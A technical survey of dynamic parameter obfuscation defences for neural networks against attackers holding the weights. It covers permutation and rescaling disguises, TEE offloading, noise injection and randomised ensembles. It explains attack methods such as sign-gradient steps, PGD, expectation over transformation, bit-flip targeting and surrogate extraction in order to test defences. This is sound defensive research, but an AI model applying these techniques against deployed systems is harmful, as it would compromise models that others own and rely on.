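# Dynamic parameter obfuscation as a defence against attackers who hold model weights

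## Attackers who hold the weights and what obfuscation can hide from them

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers in that chain set by training, and anyone who has them and knows the architecture (how the steps fit together) can run the network. Other people often get hold of the weights. A phone app that recognises images offline must include its classifier, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, take for granted that an attacker can extract the model from the app with off-the-shelf tools. A company that lets customers run its language model on their own machines also gives them the weights, at least physically.

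Dynamic parameter obfuscation is a family of defences against attackers who hold a model's weights. The defender randomises, permutes, rescales or masks the parameters while the model runs, in the hope that whatever the attacker has read or computed no longer matches them. The usual opponent is the white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) complained that papers use the term "white-box" for different situations. They instead listed what an attacker may or may not have: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm and data, the random numbers drawn at run time (or only their distribution), and permission to query the model. If obfuscation works, it does so by denying the attacker one or two of these.

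### What exact weights make possible

The best-known use of stolen weights is to make adversarial examples: inputs changed slightly, usually by following gradients, so that the model gets them wrong. The gradient with respect to the input is a list with one number for each input value (each pixel, say), giving how fast the model's error grows when that value rises a little. An attacker with the weights computes it exactly, in one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into an attack of one line:

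x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the parameters and J the error. The attacker moves every input value by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever makes the error larger.

A network small enough to do by hand shows the step. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and its non-linear step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

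h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂)

output = 3h₁ − 2h₂

Suppose a positive output means "cat", a negative one means "dog", and the input (1, 0.8) is a cat. The hidden units are 1.2 and 1.4, and the output is 0.8, which is correct. Near this input, the output rises by 8 per unit of x₁ and falls by 9 per unit of x₂. An attacker with ε = 0.1 therefore lowers x₁ and raises x₂, giving (0.9, 0.9). The output drops by 0.1 × (8 + 9) = 1.7, to −0.9, so the network misclassifies the cat as a dog. Raising both inputs by 0.1 would have lowered the output only to 0.7.

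The effect grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the sign step shifts the result by εmn, so a change too small to notice in any one pixel adds up over thousands of them. Random noise doesn't add up this way because its contributions cancel on average. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, the step raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9% and a stronger network's to 89.4%. Later attacks mostly repeat the step many times, pulling the input back inside the permitted distance after each one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) treats this repeated version, called projected gradient descent, as the usual starting point for testing a defence.

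An attacker with a full set of weights also has a working copy of the model. They can run it without paying, fine-tune it for other purposes, and develop attacks offline, where nobody counts their queries. An app puts the same model on every phone, so an adversarial example that Zhang and colleagues craft on one compromised device also works on the others, even though the attacker has no access to them.

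Finally, attackers can use gradients with respect to the parameters, which measure how changing each stored number affects the output. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) describes attacks that use these gradients to rank the stored bits and flip only the few that do the most damage. Flipping a single bit can be enough, because in the common 32-bit number format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸.

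### Three attackers and what each of them sees

Some attackers have the plain weights and the defence's source code, and lack only the random numbers the model will draw on its next run. This is the white-box setting of Athalye and colleagues, which applies to defences that add noise or drop parts of the network at random. Because the attacker knows the distribution of the noise, one option is to average gradients over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

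Other attackers see only obfuscated weights, which are transformed values that the defender exposes in place of the real ones. Typically, the defender uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the device's owner cannot read, such as Intel SGX or Arm TrustZone. Running the whole language model inside a TEE would be the simplest protection, but TEEs have little secure memory and compute far more slowly than a graphics processor (GPU). *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual compromise, which keeps the light steps in the TEE and moves the heavy matrix multiplications to the GPU, which the attacker controls. The TEE converts the protected model's weight matrix W into an obfuscated matrix W̃ and passes it to the GPU, which multiplies the input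 X by W̃ and returns the product. The TEE then uses the secret permutation, scales and masks that produced W̃ to turn XW̃ back into exactly XW.

This attacker wants a surrogate model, a reconstruction of the protected model that is good enough to use in its place. Zhou and colleagues count an attack on a classification task as successful when the surrogate comes within five percentage points of the protected model's accuracy. The owner made the protected model by fine-tuning a public checkpoint, an openly available model that the attacker can identify and download. By querying the device, the attacker can also collect some labelled data, typically less than 1% of the size of the original training set. The defence is limited by how much computation the TEE needs to undo the obfuscation. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide W very well, but to remove that mask the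 TEE would have to multiply X by a full-sized matrix of noise, which takes as much computation as the multiplication it was meant to offload. Practical schemes therefore use masks with some structure, which an attacker can look for.

Other attackers know the weights, perhaps because the model is free to download, but do not know how a particular device stores them or what secret it applies when it runs. An attacker who wants to flip a chosen bit in memory is in this position if the device stores the weights in a shuffled order. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes another case, in which software uses a secret key to transform each image just before the classifier receives it. The attacker may inspect the classifier and guess at the key but does not have it.

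Some proposals do not fit neatly into one of these positions. Duan and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to corrupt stored values but can also read every transformed weight on the device, and who lacks only the original model and the keys in the TEE. Like Zhou and colleagues, they exclude side-channel attacks (reading secrets from timing, power use and the like), so any guarantee that relies on the TEE holds only to the extent that the TEE is secure.

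### The same function from different weights

Many of these disguises rely on the long-known fact that very different sets of weights can compute the same thing. A function-preserving transformation changes the parameters but leaves every output of the model the same. Two such transformations are enough to change all six stored numbers in the two-unit network above.

Suppose we double the incoming weights of unit h₁ from (2, −1) to (4, −2). Since ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z), the unit's output also doubles. Halving its outgoing weight from 3 to 1.5 cancels this in the next layer. We then swap the two hidden units, along with their outgoing weights.

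| | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit, incoming weights | (2, −1) | (−1, 3) |
| Second hidden unit, incoming weights | (−1, 3) | (4, −2) |
| Outgoing weights | (3, −2) | (−2, 1.5) |
| Hidden values at (1, 0.8) | 1.2 and 1.4 | 1.4 and 2.4 |
| Output at (1, 0.8) | 3.6 − 2.8 = 0.8 | −2.8 + 3.6 = 0.8 |
| Output at (0.9, 0.9) | 2.7 − 3.6 = −0.9 | −3.6 + 2.7 = −0.9 |

The two also agree at every other input. Swapping hidden units does not change the output, because the output is a sum over those units and the order of the terms does not matter. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general equations for a layer of any width. In matrix form, with biases left out, the defender replaces the weight matrices W₁ and W₂ of two consecutive layers with DPW₁ and W₂P⁻¹D⁻¹, where P is a permutation matrix and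 D is a diagonal matrix of positive scales. Because ReLU(DPz) = DP·ReLU(z), the factor DP passes through the ReLU and cancels with its inverse in the second layer.

The scales have to be positive, since ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z). *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) explains that the output layer can't be rescaled this way because no later layer can undo the scales. Rescaling also requires ReLU or a function that scales like it. Many language models use smoother functions such as GELU, for which doubling the input does not double the result. At those points, Duan and colleagues use only permutation, which works with any function that acts on each unit separately. Where a network splits into branches and adds them together again, they apply the same permutation to each branch.

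Besides permuting and rescaling, a defender can insert extra units whose outgoing weights are zero, or duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses both constructions to rebuild networks without changing what they compute.

### What the disguise cannot hide

The gradient with respect to the input measures how the output changes when the input changes, so it depends on the weights only through the function they compute. If the disguised network f̃ satisfies f̃(x) = f(x) for every x, then f̃ and f have the same gradient wherever it exists. In the small network, the disguised version's slopes at (1, 0.8) are −2·(−1) + 1.5·4 = 8 and −2·3 + 1.5·(−2) = −9, the same as in the original. The attacker therefore takes the same step and again gets "dog".

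A function-preserving disguise cannot stop anyone who can run and differentiate the whole disguised model from making adversarial examples, however many permutations the defender chooses from and however often the defender changes them. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier tools that pad a mobile model with redundant parts for the same reason. The padded copies still give the same outputs for the same inputs, so attacks transfer between them. The attacker does not need to recover the original weights. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) reports that it is often possible to reconstruct a deep ReLU network up to permutation and scaling. The remaining ambiguity does not make adversarial examples any harder to produce.

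This argument assumes that the attacker has access to the whole model. If a TEE runs some of the steps, the attacker cannot differentiate through them directly and has to estimate gradients from the outputs or build a surrogate model. Function-preserving obfuscation can hide how the stored weights correspond to the original ones. This gives some protection against a thief who sees only parts of the model, but less than the number of possible keys suggests. The number of ways to order the units in a 768-unit layer has nearly 1,900 digits, but an attacker may be able to avoid searching through them by matching columns against the public checkpoint.

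The correspondence also matters to an attacker who wants to corrupt a particular value. At the input (1, 0.8), the most influential stored number in the original small network is the first, the weight from x₁ into h₁. The output changes 3 times as fast as that weight does. In the disguised network, the most influential number is the last, with a factor of 2.4. An attacker who worked out the target on a downloaded copy and then corrupted the same position on the device would change a less sensitive weight. But an attacker who can read the disguised numbers can repeat the calculation on them. Duan and colleagues assume their attacker can read them, and their defence combines the permutation with error-correcting codes and averages the predictions of several slightly noisy copies.

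### Disguises that change the function

To spoil input gradients, the defender has to make the model compute a different function from the one the attacker differentiates. The difference has to come from random draws or a key, because an attacker who knew exactly which function was about to run would differentiate that one. Changing the function usually reduces accuracy, because a trained network is already close to the best its maker could get.

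Random changes also protect less when the attacker can try again. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a network with random layers stopped at most 5.19% of the adversarial examples that an attacker had prepared on another device. When the attacker could make ten attempts, the figure fell to 0.78%.

Their own proposal, VeilNN, instead gives each device a permanently different model. Among other changes, it factors a weight matrix into directions and strengths (its singular values) and perturbs the strengths differently for each user. This reduced accuracy by an average of 3.29% over the recommended range of settings. An attacker holding one device's model fooled the other devices 45.51% of the time, compared with 80.03% for an attacker who had the original model.

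The theory offered for it is weaker than the measurement. Zhang and colleagues assume small perturbations and bound the attack's success by a constant times the cosine of the angle between the adversarial directions of two devices. But if no singular value changes by more than 10%, their formula gives a cosine of at least 0.98, which lowers the bound by at most 2%. The 45.51% is also for an attacker with one device. An attacker with ten phones could look for a single change that fools all ten models, and I expect it would transfer better to an eleventh.

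A key differs from a random draw because the defender picks one and keeps it. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) proposed an early keyed classifier in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*. Their attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can observe the output for any input, but has no direct access to the block that contains the key. An attacker can still plan an attack without the key. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), where the secret is a fixed bit string, the attacker treats the string as a random variable, assigns probabilities to the ways the defender might have generated it, and optimises the attack under that uncertainty.

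### Why the attacker gets to know the defence

The designer of an adaptive attack knows everything about the defence except its secret key or random draws. This convention comes from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle, after a text of 1883. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies it to machine learning, holding that defenders cannot reasonably expect their algorithm to stay secret but may withhold a small amount of information, like a cryptographic key. Software leaks, and a leaked design takes far longer to replace than a leaked key.

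The convention also guards against mistaking a failed attack for a secure model, which is easy to do with obfuscation. An off-the-shelf attack may fail because the defence has disrupted its gradients, even though the adversarial examples still exist and another method could find them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on disrupted gradients; they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Testing then improved, but not enough. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they selected, although nearly all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed twelve recent language-model defences against malicious prompts, most of them with success rates above 90%. Those twelve do not disguise weights, so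 the result is relevant to how defences should be tested but is not direct evidence about permutations or masks.

Slowing an attack down does little to strengthen a defence. If a cluster of GPUs can break a scheme in a day, Nasr and colleagues would not consider it hard to break in the sense that an encryption key is.

Carlini and colleagues require any secret that a defender holds back to be easy to replace and impossible for an attacker to extract by querying the system. Fresh random numbers at each run meet both requirements. A fixed vector added to the model's output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The image-scrambling key does poorly on the first, since changing it means retraining the classifier. A secret permutation of the weights is easy to replace, but preventing its extraction is harder because the attacker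 can examine the permuted weights as well as query the system.

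## Noise added to weights and activations

A random number drawn afresh at every run is the easiest secret to replace, and several defences keep nothing else secret from a white-box attacker. The trained weights stay fixed between runs, and at each inference the model uses the new draw to add noise to them or to the activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next).

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each pixel value by at most ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack. A good undefended network has about 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

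### Where the noise goes

The simplest design adds Gaussian noise to every weight. In 2014 Gu and Rigazio proposed L1, which adds noise to the input image, and L*, which also adds it inside the network. They did not specify whether the inner noise applied to the weights or the activations. Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to the weights and introduced L+, which leaves the image unchanged. L+ draws a separate number for each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and adds it to that weight before classifying the image. Because σ is the same for every weight, the noise can be large relative to small weights and negligible relative to large ones. Potdevin and colleagues therefore also tried noise proportional to each weight, with a majority vote over several noisy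 copies of the model.

In parametric noise injection, which He, Rakin and Fan published in 2019, a layer uses w + αη in place of its weights w. Here η is fresh Gaussian noise, and the network learns α, the strength of the noise, along with its other parameters.

Stochastic activation pruning, which Dhillon and colleagues proposed in 2018, randomly sets some of each layer's activations to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. The probability of zeroing an activation depends on its size. The method resembles dropout, a common training technique, but dropout treats all units alike and normally stops when training ends.

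Setting activations to zero lowers accuracy. In *Defensive Tensorization*, Bulat, Kossaifi and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this by randomising a factorised form of the weights instead. They write the four-dimensional weight array of a convolutional layer (filters, input channels, height and width) as a core array multiplied by a matrix along each dimension (a Tucker decomposition). At each inference, the model keeps each index along each dimension of the core with probability θ, zeroes the others, and rebuilds the full weights from what is left. A core entry survives only if the model keeps its index along all four dimensions, so at θ = 0.8 only about 0.8⁴ = 41% of the entries survive. The rebuilt weights have no pattern of zeros, but they differ from run to run. The network tolerates this variation because it was trained with the same dropout.

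Ma, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, multiply the input of one convolutional layer, element by element, by

W = μ + σ ⊙ δ

where δ is fresh standard Gaussian noise, ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, and training adjusts both μ and σ. Despite the name, these "random weights" act on activations. When Ma and colleagues put the noise into the layer's filters instead, clean accuracy fell from 83.69% to 68.11% and robust accuracy from 69.27% to 55.34%.

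### Averaging over the draws

Write r for the random draw and L(x, r) for the model's error on image x with that draw. The attacker cannot know r in advance, so a sensible goal is to raise the average error over all draws. Suppose that the noise takes values r₁, r₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …. The average error is then Σ pᵢL(x, rᵢ), and because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives,

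∇ₓ Σ pᵢL(x, rᵢ) = Σ pᵢ∇ₓL(x, rᵢ)

For continuous noise an integral replaces the sum, and the step still holds as long as the gradients stay within bounds. In the usual notation, where E stands for the average over draws,

∇ₓE[L(x, r)] = E[∇ₓL(x, r)]

The gradient of the expectation over the noise r equals the expected gradient, which the attacker can estimate without knowing the defender's next draw. In a method called expectation over transformation, the attacker draws k samples of r from the same distribution, computes a gradient for each, and averages them.

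The derivation holds only if the probabilities pᵢ do not depend on the image x. This is true of Gaussian noise of fixed strength, but not of stochastic activation pruning, where the probabilities depend on the activations and therefore on x. The exact gradient for pruning has a second term, Σ L(x, rᵢ)∇ₓpᵢ, which simple averaging leaves out. EOT therefore only approximates the gradient for this defence, but the approximation is good enough to break it.

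The number of draws the attacker needs depends on how much the gradient varies between draws and how accurate the estimate must be. Suppose the gradient's component for one pixel has mean g and standard deviation s across draws. The variances of independent draws add, so the sum of k draws has variance ks² and their average has variance s²/k. The sampling error is therefore s/√k, and halving it takes four times as many draws.

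Sign-based attacks use only the direction of each component. If the noise is normal and g is positive, the average has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−g√k/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With g = 1 and s = 3, the noise is three times as large as the signal:

| Draws averaged | Sampling error | Chance of the wrong sign | Effect of one step, compared with the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
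| 1 | 3.00 | 37% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 15% | 71% |
| 20 | 0.67 | 7% | 86% |
| 30 | 0.55 | 3% | 93% |

The last column is the share of correct signs minus the share of wrong ones, assuming every pixel in the image behaves like this one. Even a single draw gives the attacker about a quarter of the ideal effect.

An attacker who takes many small steps can also use a fresh draw at each step, so that the errors cancel along the way. After 30 steps, the pixel in the example has moved the wrong way overall in only about 5% of cases. If the attacker instead uses one draw for the whole attack, the pixel moves the wrong way in 37% of cases, however many steps they take. This difference matters a great deal for random weight sampling.

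Ma and colleagues designed their noise to make the gradients from two draws dissimilar, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). In the example above, with every pixel alike, that cosine is about 1/(1 + 3²) = 0.1, so any two draws give nearly perpendicular gradients. An average of 30 draws still gets 97% of the signs right. Low similarity means the attacker needs more draws, but averaging them can still recover the direction they have in common. Ma and colleagues also prove only a modest guarantee, a lower bound of less than one half on the probability of low similarity. They found that the condition held for 45.58% of sampled pairs.

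Noise could give more lasting protection if it flattened the average error, so that E[L(x, r)] barely rose anywhere near the image. Averaging would not help the attacker then, because the averaged model would be robust too. An evaluation of each design therefore needs to measure how much of its robustness remains when the attacker averages.

### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues call gradients obfuscated when a defence's design makes them useless, and they describe three causes. Gradients shatter when some step has no derivative, or a misleading one, as when a model rounds its input to a few levels. The attacker runs that step unchanged on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Gradients vanish or explode when the defence runs a long loop before classifying, a problem the attacker can avoid with a change of variable. Gradients become stochastic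 when the model draws random numbers, in which case the attacker uses EOT.

Stochastic activation pruning is the only one of the seven defences from 2018 that Athalye and colleagues found to rely on one of these effects that randomises the inside of the network. Dhillon and colleagues had tested it with an attack that took one step along the gradient from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step. They also had to fix exploding gradients caused by division by numbers close to zero. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). Accuracy at the larger ε was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten runs.

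Another of the seven defences, which randomly resized and padded each image, shows why an attacker should keep drawing new random samples. Its designers had attacked it with a small fixed set of paddings, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they considered an attack over many more paddings computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled from the whole distribution and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. The earlier attack had overfitted, producing images that were misclassified under the paddings in the set but under few others.

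They also listed symptoms that suggest a defence is hiding its gradients:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack;
- an attack that uses no gradients succeeds more often than one that does;
- an attack with no limit on the distortion still fails on some images;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradients find none;
- a larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

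The symptoms are useful for reading later papers, because anyone can check some of them against the published tables.

### How later designs tested themselves

Potdevin and colleagues assumed an attacker who can read the model but not its random seed. They tested a weaker attacker, generating adversarial examples on an undefended network, VGG19, with six standard attacks at default settings and then checking whether the noisy versions still misclassified them. They did not average gradients over the noise, so the results show how well noise disrupts a finished adversarial example but provide little evidence about an adaptive attack.

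Some of those attacks, such as DeepFool, search for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image. The resulting image sits just across the boundary between two classes, and almost any disturbance can push it back, so a high score against DeepFool is poor evidence that a noisy model is robust. In one variant, Ma and colleagues left σ unconstrained during training, and it shrank towards zero for most pixels, which nearly removed the noise. Accuracy under DeepFool still rose from 0.35% to 78.39%, while accuracy under 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) rose only from 52.16% to 54.59%.

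Even on this lenient test, L1, which disturbs only the image, did better overall than L+ and L*, which disturb the weights. Some adversarial examples also appeared immune to every kind of noise, fooling nearly all of the separately randomised copies of the model (up to 128).

Bulat and colleagues also attacked the randomised model itself. Their main results for a network without adversarial training are below. They ran PGD for ten steps. AutoAttack is a widely used set of attacks that Croce and Hein released in 2020.

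| Tensorized network | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| θ = 0.95 | 94.5% | 27.0% | 30.0% |
| θ = 0.9 | 93.0% | 28.1% | 35.4% |
| θ = 0.8 | 90.1% | 42.9% | 37.5% |

These data show two of the symptoms. AutoAttack is supposed to be the stronger test, but at θ = 0.95 and θ = 0.9 it left more images correctly classified than ten steps of PGD did. And when Bulat and colleagues doubled the perturbation limit ε from 8 to 16 in another iterative attack, accuracy at θ = 0.95 rose from 26.6% to 27.0% rather than falling. They acknowledge that the model is noticeably less robust against AutoAttack and leave the matter to later work.

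They also ran an EOT test, with 500 steps and up to 20 draws per step, on what they call their best model. It kept 54.9% accuracy at ε = 8/255, and raising the number of draws to 20 did not significantly help the attacker. This model seems much more likely to be the one that combines θ = 0.95 with adversarial training than the noise-only model at θ = 0.8. The combined model gave their highest scores, including 75.4% under the ten-step attack, so the longer attack with averaging would have lowered its accuracy by about 20 points. If they tested the noise-only model instead, the averaged attack did worse than the ten-step one, which would suggest that something was wrong with the attack.

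In a further experiment, Bulat and colleagues gave an "omniscient" attacker the full weights before any dropout. A θ = 0.9 network kept 74.1% accuracy on the PGD examples this attacker computed, far above the 28.1% in the table. This mostly shows that the attacker used the information badly, although Bulat and colleagues take it as a sign of strength. Someone with the full weights can apply the dropout themselves and attack the randomised network, as in the table.

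Random weight sampling reported the highest scores of the group. The figures here are for ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image classifier, and both versions had adversarial training:

| Attack | No random weights | With random weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.84% | 83.69% |
| One sign step | 56.70% | 66.49% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 52.16% | 69.48% |
| AutoAttack | 47.69% | 73.56% |

Without the noise, accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger, as expected. With the noise, accuracy rises, and the single-step attack is the most effective of the three. The cause is probably the evaluation procedure given in Ma and colleagues' paper, in which the attacker draws δ once, uses it for every step, and then faces a model with a new δ. More steps only fit the image more closely to a draw that the model will never use again. This would also explain why accuracy stayed within about a point of 69% as they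 raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100. One symptom is missing, since Square, a gradient-free attack, did worse than the gradient-based ones and left accuracy at 77.73%. But Square compares the model's outputs before and after small changes to the image, and noise in those outputs makes the comparison harder.

In their *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness through Random Sampling under Constraints* (2023), Ma and colleagues retrained the model and let the attacker make one fresh draw at each step. They report that accuracy was then 6.8% above the baseline without noise and 13.4% below the earlier result. If both figures are percentage points, they don't quite agree, because applying them to the table gives accuracies of about 59% and 56% respectively. At either accuracy, most of the original 17-point gain is gone. The attacker did not average over several draws per step,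 and averaging ten or twenty might well lower accuracy further.

Ma and colleagues say the drop occurs because resampling increases the correlation between the gradients at attack time and those at inference. This is the intended effect of EOT.

### How much adversarial training contributes

In adversarial training, which needs no randomness, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the resulting images correctly. Among the nine defences of 2018, a network that Madry and colleagues had trained this way kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it obfuscated its gradients. Several noisy designs also use adversarial training, so their headline figures reflect both the noise and the training.

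Ma and colleagues most clearly separate the effect of noise from that of adversarial training. Without adversarial training, their random weights raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 3.44% against the weak attacker who keeps one draw. Adversarial training without noise gives 52.16%. Combining the two gives between 56% and 59% against fresh draws. Nearly all of the robustness in this design therefore comes from adversarial training, and the noise adds perhaps 4 to 7 points. Part of that gain may come from a real flattening of the average error, but a test with one draw per step is too weak to show whether it does.

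The variant with a free σ supports the same conclusion. Training drove σ towards zero, so Ma and colleagues had to impose a lower bound to keep the noise on.

The same supplement compares parametric noise injection with adversarially trained baselines without noise on four versions of ResNet. Under PGD, the noisy networks had between 43.5% and 48.5% accuracy, while the baselines had between 48.6% and 50.3%. The noisy networks' clean accuracy was 4 to 10 points higher, so the method seems to have given up some robustness for clean accuracy. These figures come from a paper on a rival design, and the table warrants some caution because 54.62% appears six times in the columns for two other methods, which looks like a copying error. The column for parametric noise injection does not have this problem.

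The results for Defensive Tensorization are harder to interpret. With noise alone, it kept 37.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at θ = 0.8, far more than the 3.44% above. The two kinds of noise may have different effects, because its dropout disturbs layers throughout the network and removes more than half of each core, whereas random weight sampling changes a single layer. However, Bulat and colleagues don't give the number of draws for the AutoAttack result, and the version with averaging was run on their best model, which they don't identify. In the ten-step test, adversarial training alone scored 44%, noise alone 42.9%, and the combination 75.4%. The combination scored only 54.9% under the longer attack, which suggests that much of the large gain from combining the two defences does not hold up.

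### Testing randomised models since 2022

Surviving EOT is itself weaker evidence than it looks. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, studied models that apply a random sequence of image transformations, such as blurring and rotation, to several copies of the input and average the predictions. They first tuned the transformations to make the defence as strong as they could, and then attacked it three ways. Imagenette, a ten-class selection of larger photographs, used ε = 16/255:

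| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| Ordinary EOT | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| AutoAttack combined with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| Their own attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

An evaluation using only ordinary EOT would have overestimated the Imagenette model's robust accuracy at 70.79%. Sitawarin and colleagues changed the attack's loss function and update method, drawing on earlier work on transfer attacks and noisy optimisation, and they attribute their success to lower gradient variance. This fits the √k rule. When the gradient is very noisy, a practical number of draws still leaves a large error, so an attacker gains more from a less noisy objective than from a few more draws. They also found that AutoAttack did worse than plain EOT on both datasets, so its reputation on ordinary models does not carry over to randomised ones. The experiments randomise the input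 rather than the weights, but an attacker faces the same estimation problem in both cases.

AutoAttack's version for randomised models keeps its gradient attacks and averages each gradient over repeated random draws. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, use it with 20 draws as their main test. In their classifier, small groups of numbers behave like coupled oscillators, starting from random positions and pulling on their neighbours for a few steps. They report 76.63% robust accuracy (standard deviation 0.76 points) on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 without adversarial training. But the classifier's clean accuracy is lower than that of large adversarially trained models.

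Habibi and colleagues go well beyond the checks made on the earlier designs, adding PGD with up to 100 steps, five restarts and five draws per gradient, the gradient-free Square attack, and examples transferred from another network. These checks cover several of the symptoms that Athalye and colleagues listed. Habibi and colleagues attribute their result to the oscillators, together with a form of pretraining in which the network learns to predict one view of an image from another. They do not credit the randomness, which appears in the evaluation mainly as a complication for the attack. The oscillators alone scored 64.98%, and the same pretraining on an ordinary ResNet gave almost nothing.

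The figures are self-reported. A gain as large as the one on Imagenette would be a major advance without adversarial training, but similar gains in earlier randomised models have often come from attacks that were too weak. This is a good reason to wait for someone else to design an attack for this particular model.

### What the noise costs

The loss of accuracy depends on how much noise the design adds. At θ = 0.8, Defensive Tensorization lowers clean accuracy from 95.3% to 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 62.6% on CIFAR-100. For L+ and L*, Potdevin and colleagues found that the network still correctly classified about 91% of the images it had classified correctly without noise when the noise was set to block the most adversarial examples. For that share to reach 99%, σ had to be below 0.0005.

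Clean accuracy was slightly higher with random weight sampling than without it, but the baseline was an adversarially trained network, which had already lost some clean accuracy in exchange for robustness. The same study's ResNet-18 also reached only 84.17% with ordinary training, compared with 95.3% for the ResNet-18 of Bulat and colleagues, so the whole comparison starts from a low level of accuracy.

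All of these designs can classify an image with a single forward pass and some random draws. The draws take little computation if the noise is added to only one layer. L+ needs a new random number for every weight, which for VGG19 is about 144 million draws per image, while L1 needs about 150,000 (one for each of the three colour values in each of 224 × 224 pixels). L1 also protected better in the tests of Potdevin and colleagues, so the extra draws have no clear benefit.

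An attack that uses k noise draws per step needs k times as many forward and backward passes. The heaviest test by Bulat and colleagues used up to 500 × 20 = 10,000 per image, which a modern GPU can do in seconds for a network as small as ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly may need fewer, because the attack only has to succeed on one draw.

A defender can recover some accuracy by running several noisy copies and combining their answers. Potdevin and colleagues tried up to 127 copies. Large ensembles lost less clean accuracy, but adversarial examples that fooled one randomised ensemble were more likely to fool the others than with L1. Averaging the outputs of m copies cuts their random variation by a factor of √m, so running more copies brings the model closer to the fixed function that the attacker is estimating.

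## Random or secret choice among several models

Averaging works well against noise because every run is a slight variation on the same model. A defender could instead keep several distinct models and pick one at random for each query. In most work on this idea, the attacker has the weights of every model and knows how often the defender picks each one, but does not know which will answer the next query.

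Pinot and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, made the best-known case for random choice. They used game theory to argue that for every fixed classifier there is a more robust randomised one, at least against an attacker who does not also randomise. Their randomised ensemble runs one randomly chosen model per query, whereas an ordinary ensemble runs all its models and combines their answers. A query therefore takes no more computation than it would with a single model.

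Morphence, which Amich and Eshete proposed in 2021, is a moving-target defence, meaning that the defender keeps replacing what the attacker has studied. It derives a pool of models from one base model by perturbing the weights and retraining, and answers each query with the most confident model in the pool. After a set number of queries, it replaces the pool with a new one.

Double-Win Quant, which Fu and colleagues published in the same year, keeps one set of weights and randomises the precision, the number of bits used for each value. A weight of 0.3 becomes 0.25 when rounded to steps of 1/8, and about 0.297 with steps of 1/128. Fu and colleagues found that adversarial examples made at one precision often fail at another, so they choose the precision at random for each inference and train the network to work at all of them.

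### A game with two classifiers

Suppose two models both classify an image correctly. Changes A and B to the image are both within the permitted distance, but A fools only model 1 and B fools only model 2.

| | Defender runs model 1 | Defender runs model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker submits A | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
| Attacker submits B | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |

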